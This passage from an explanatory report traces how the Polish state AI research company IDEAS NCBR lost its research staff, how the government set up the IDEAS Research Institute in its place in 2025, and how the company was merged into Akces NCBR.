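The company lost 55% of its scientific staff in 15 months, with well over half of that loss in the last three months. The number of other employees fell only from 43 to 36. The change of president may not have caused all of the decline in 2024, because the spending freeze had already stopped the company from recruiting new doctoral students.

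The company still had 54 scientists in March 2025, but all their former research leaders had left. It had stopped looking for new group leaders and no longer saw a reason to buy more computing power. In April its president told the auditors that it wanted to continue research and was considering a small team of experts to coordinate the work in place of the former leaders. It also planned to merge the remaining groups and teams.

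## The new IDEAS Research Institute and the end of the old company

On 3 October 2024, eight days after the supervisory board's vote, two ministers promised Sankowski a new institute. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, said that he, science minister Dariusz Wieczorek and Sankowski were discussing how to resolve the dispute, and that the government was "working to calm the situation". According to TVP World, the digital affairs, science and defence ministries would take part. Wieczorek expected to finish the legal work by the end of the year and wanted the institute to be fully operational by 1 January 2025.

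The ministers had therefore picked a director before anyone in government had formally assessed whether Poland needed the institute. The digital affairs ministry's order of 7 November, *Zarządzenie w sprawie powołania Zespołu roboczego do przeprowadzenia postępowania przygotowawczego* (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2024), set up a team of 12 to make that assessment and gave it two months, until early January, which was after the planned opening. The team included an official from the science ministry, a colonel from the defence ministry and Tomasz Trzciński, who had led one of the company's research groups and later took a senior post at the institute. The team was unlikely to advise against the plan.

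The IT chamber PIIT had welcomed the announcement in October but had doubts once it saw the details. In a letter of 10 February 2025 to deputy digital affairs minister Dariusz Standerski, PIIT (2025) pointed out that Poland's 2020 AI policy had instead proposed a "virtual" institute, in which existing research centres would work as a network and keep their independence. The ministry had published similar recommendations in December 2024. PIIT thought one institution could not cover so wide a field. It wanted the central body to run the network and help Polish institutions join international projects, without taking leading scientists away from universities.

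The worry about universities was reasonable, since both of the company's first group leaders had come from the University of Warsaw. But the immediate problem was that the company's departing teams needed a common employer, and a network of existing centres would not have given them one. The government adopted the centralised version two weeks later.

### What the government created

Rada Ministrów's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie utworzenia Instytutu Badawczego IDEAS* (2025), the regulation that the Council of Ministers adopted on 25 February, appeared in the Journal of Laws the next day as item 238. It created a research institute under an act of 2010 that governs such bodies. The institute's tasks are:

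- research and development in the sciences, engineering and social sciences, especially with AI;
- research on military cybersecurity and national defence, and putting the results into use;
- adapting research results for practical use;
- international cooperation;
- using research results in services for public administration;
- any other task that a supervising minister assigns.

The defence minister supervises the military work, and the digital affairs minister supervises the other listed tasks. The minister who assigns an additional task is responsible for it. The digital affairs minister also had to provide PLN 20 million, furniture and equipment, and the free use of offices at 27 Królewska Street in Warsaw, the ministry's address.

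The science ministry was one of the three partners in the October announcement, but it has no supervisory role over the institute under the regulation. It continued to oversee NCBR, so the institute and the company answered to different ministers. This probably made it harder to transfer whole teams, with their grants and equipment, from the company to the institute.

The institute could not start work immediately. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie w sprawie nadania statutu Instytutowi Badawczemu IDEAS* (2025) gave it a statute on 7 April, and the institute entered the court register on 15 April, three and a half months after the target date. By then, all the research leaders had left the company.

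| | The company in 2024 | The institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Limited company owned by NCBR | State research institute with its own legal personality |
| Supervision | NCBR, under the science minister | Digital affairs and defence ministers |
| Choice of head | Supervisory board, after a qualification procedure | Under the 2010 act; ministers announced the first director in advance |
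| Main funding | Capital payments from NCBR | Start-up money from the digital affairs ministry |
| Purpose | Research, training and commercialisation | Research, practical use and services for the state |
| Defence | Individual projects | A task set by regulation |
| Scientific council | Advisory; its term ran out in July 2024 | One of the institute's two governing bodies |

### What changed and what stayed the same

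NIK had objected that the law did not allow NCBR to own a company that mainly did basic research. Under the new rules, the institute's first task is research, so that objection no longer applies. Its statute still allows commercial work, such as programming, consultancy and leasing intellectual property, but the institute must keep separate accounts for this and spend the income on its main tasks. It can also support start-ups and advise the government on AI policy. The government think tank that NCBR planned for the company in 2020 was meant to give such advice.

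Scientists also have a stronger formal position at the institute. Its scientific council can pass binding resolutions as well as give opinions, while the company's council had no comparable power. The institute's council must meet at least every three months and has 25 members: ten from the institute's staff, five representatives of each supervising minister, and five people from science or business. Decisions need a simple majority, so the five members from science or business could decide the vote if the staff and the ministers' representatives disagreed.

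A later amendment, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie zmieniające zarządzenie w sprawie nadania statutu Instytutowi Badawczemu IDEAS* (2026), reserved six of the council's ten staff seats for full-time researchers with a habilitation or the title of professor, two for more junior researchers and two for technical staff. The institute therefore needs at least six of these senior researchers on full-time contracts to fill its council.

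The statute requires the institute to advertise each research post for at least 14 days, including on the European Commission's jobs portal, assess candidates in a way that makes their results comparable, and publish the outcome. The director appoints the selection committee but cannot sit on it. These are sensible rules, and similar ones would have helped in September 2024, when the supervisory board's minutes contained no scores. But they apply only to researchers. The director is appointed under the 2010 act, and the ministers had announced Sankowski's name before the post existed. The company's board, by contrast, had advertised the presidency and interviewed two people.

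Ministers also have more direct influence over the institute's management than they had over the company's. Each of the two ministers appoints one deputy director, sets that deputy's pay and can dismiss them. The director makes all decisions outside the council's remit, but has to work with deputies who depend on two different ministers for their jobs. At the company, a minister who wanted to influence the management had to go through NCBR and the supervisory board. That arrangement did not work well in 2024. The more direct one makes responsibility clearer, but does not protect the institute from a change of government.

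Funding is still uncertain from year to year. The PLN 20 million equalled about seven months of the company's 2024 spending. In June 2025, four members of parliament asked how the government would measure the institute's work over its first three years, and whether there would be targets for publications, deployments or commercialisation. In reply, Standerski (2025) gave no figures. He said the grant agreement set goals for 2025 and the institute was working on a strategy for later years. The institute had action plans for 2025 and 2026, but did not yet have a longer-term plan, a strategy for raising money from research funders, or rules on conflicts of interest.

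Some of this is normal for an organisation that had been running for 11 weeks, as Standerski pointed out. But the company's weak commercial targets had just caused a long dispute, and the government had started a successor without saying publicly what it expected in return for its money. If the targets appear only in annual grant agreements, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the institute is doing better than the company did.

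### Defence

The company had worked on security through projects such as R-GRID, but its structure gave the military no say. At the institute, the defence minister has a deputy director, five council seats and the power to assign tasks. When the government launched the institute, defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said that armies would use AI to plan and manage future battles and to train soldiers. Polish Radio's *Poland launches new research institute to advance AI* (2025) listed planned research areas including machine vision, computer graphics and natural language processing, with uses in defence, public administration and urban development.

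Defence gives the institute a second powerful sponsor and a customer with practical needs, which the company lacked. It also limits openness. Standerski told parliament that when a ministry commissions work, the ministry has the rights to the results and decides whether to share them. Researchers who build their careers on publications may be reluctant to do much work on those terms. The scientific council was to set the rules on access to other research.

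### The institute up to late 2026

Two of the company's four group leaders run the institute. Sankowski is the director, and Trzciński is the director for research and development and also heads ELLIS Unit Warsaw. ELLIS's *Tomasz Trzciński* also lists him at Warsaw University of Technology, so he kept his university affiliation after the move.

The ELLIS unit, which had given the company its place in a selective European network, went with them. ELLIS (2025) still listed the company as the unit's host in February 2025, when the unit had 13 researchers. ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *Unit Warsaw* gave April or May 2025 as the expected date of the move. The institute is now the main host. According to Standerski, it was not holding formal talks with any university in July 2025, but the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology became co-hosts that December. Shared hosting partly answers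 PIIT's concern, because the universities now have a formal place in the unit and do not just lose people to it.

ELLIS's *Unit Warsaw* lists six research areas, several of which match the company's old groups and teams. Algorithms and learned data structures were Sankowski's subject, and efficient machine learning for computer vision was Trzciński's. Game theory for security is close to the work of Tomasz Michalak's team. The other areas are sequential decision-making, interpretable AI, and autonomous agents and the alignment of language models. The list shows that much of the research programme survived, but it doesn't prove that all of the company's leaders moved to the institute, because the unit now includes two universities.

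The institute has also been building its own teams. It received PLN 1.39 million from the science ministry in December 2025 (Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego, 2025), only about 4% of what the company spent in 2024. In July 2026 the institute advertised two professorships in separate notices on the same day. One was in a team that applies machine learning to control, graphs and networks (Instytut Badawczy IDEAS, *Konkurs na stanowisko naukowe*, 2026), and the other was a full-time post in the cybersecurity team (Instytut Badawczy IDEAS, 2026). The company also had a team on graphs and networks.

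The institute's most visible success came in November 2026, when the European Commission chose the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) to run a pilot for a "virtual institute", a single research programme spread over many existing centres. ELAI grew partly out of ELLIS. According to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026), ELAI has 33 partner institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the Swiss federal institutes in Zurich and Lausanne, and the IDEAS Research Institute is the only one from Poland. The University of Copenhagen leads the project, which starts on 1 January 2027 once the partners have signed the grant agreement.

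The Commission has set aside EUR 17 million for ELAI over five years. Split equally, this would give each partner about EUR 100,000 a year, enough for a few researchers at most. Trzciński said that membership would give the institute and the ELLIS unit access to joint European funding and to leading scientists elsewhere. That access is probably worth more than the initial grant. Membership is also good evidence that other European researchers take the institute seriously. Poland's centralised institute has now joined a European network of the kind PIIT had wanted within Poland.

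### The company under Borowik

Grzegorz Borowik took over the company on 1 October 2024, two days before the ministers announced a rival institute under his predecessor. He tried to steer the company towards business. In November it held IDEAHACK, a two-day hackathon on turning science into business, as part of a European project. It began work on a new strategy in the same quarter, and in December it adopted its commercialisation plan for the independent teams, whose heads were already leaving or would soon leave.

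By 31 March 2025 the company had changed course again, setting up a project team to prepare a merger with Akces NCBR and drafting a new organisational structure. NIK concluded that the loss of the research leaders and the lapse of the Scientific Council had in practice left the company unable to do research, and that this led to the idea of the merger. Borowik's presidency lasted less than eight months. The supervisory board delegated one of its members to carry out the president's duties from 27 May.

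The supervisory board advertised for a new president in July, and the notice makes it fairly clear that the board no longer wanted someone to build up a research centre. IDEAS NCBR (2025) asked for practical knowledge of running commercial companies, and for knowledge and experience of restructuring them. Familiarity with AI and commercialisation was only an additional asset, alongside English and a degree in law, economics or finance. The suggested interview topics began with restructuring and ended with research. The board was to choose the best candidate based on the marks awarded.

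Małgorzata Ciechomska, by then the company's chief executive, signed the merger plan on 23 September. At that time, the only management board member listed on the company's website was a lawyer who had worked on the merger that formed the telecoms company Orange Polska.

### The merger with Akces NCBR

NCBR owned both companies outright, so the merger was legally simple. Under IDEAS NCBR's *Merger Plan* (2025), Akces NCBR would take over all of IDEAS NCBR's assets and liabilities without issuing new shares. The law did not require an outside expert to examine the plan, or IDEAS NCBR to pass a resolution on its own merger. Once the court registered the merger, IDEAS NCBR would cease to exist without liquidation.

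The plan valued the company at PLN 11.6 million on 1 August 2025, based on its net assets, although NCBR had paid in at least PLN 85 million. The company had already spent most of the money, and a balance sheet does not include the value of trained scientists and published papers. Most of what the public had paid for was no longer in the company for Akces NCBR to take over. The plan also gives the share capital as PLN 52 million, up from the PLN 50 million that NIK recorded at the end of June, so NCBR seems to have put in more money over the summer.

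The merger took effect on 12 December 2025. IDEAS NCBR announced that Akces NCBR had become a party to all its contracts and that cooperation would continue unchanged. These contracts would have included those of any remaining staff and any grant agreements still in force. The company also said that the IDEAS Research Institute was "not affiliated in any way" with its activities. That is legally correct, and the clarification was useful because the names are so similar. But in people and research, the institute is much more clearly the company's successor than Akces NCBR is.

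Akces NCBR was smaller than the company it absorbed and had serious problems of its own. NCBR had paid PLN 32.8 million into it by June 2025. Under the original plan, Akces NCBR was to earn PLN 24 million from outside NCBR by the end of 2024, but it had earned none. It ran no new programmes for start-ups in 2024, partly because NCBR had not clearly asked the science minister for permission to fund them. NIK calculated that each PLN 300,000 grant, with its accompanying mentoring, had cost the state PLN 2.8 million by March 2025. Akces NCBR advertised a management post whose duties included helping to restructure the company, carrying out a recovery plan and fully integrating operations after the merger.

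The merger spared NCBR the cost of running two sets of boards, but it could not restore the research teams. Akces NCBR now supports start-ups and scientists who want to test whether there is a market for their results. On 12 March 2026 it signed an agreement with the National Science Centre (NCN), which funds basic research. According to NCN (2026), the two want to identify projects with commercial promise earlier and plan their further development. IDEAS NCBR had never managed the stage between a paper and a product, and Akces NCBR now has to look for suitable projects at other institutions.
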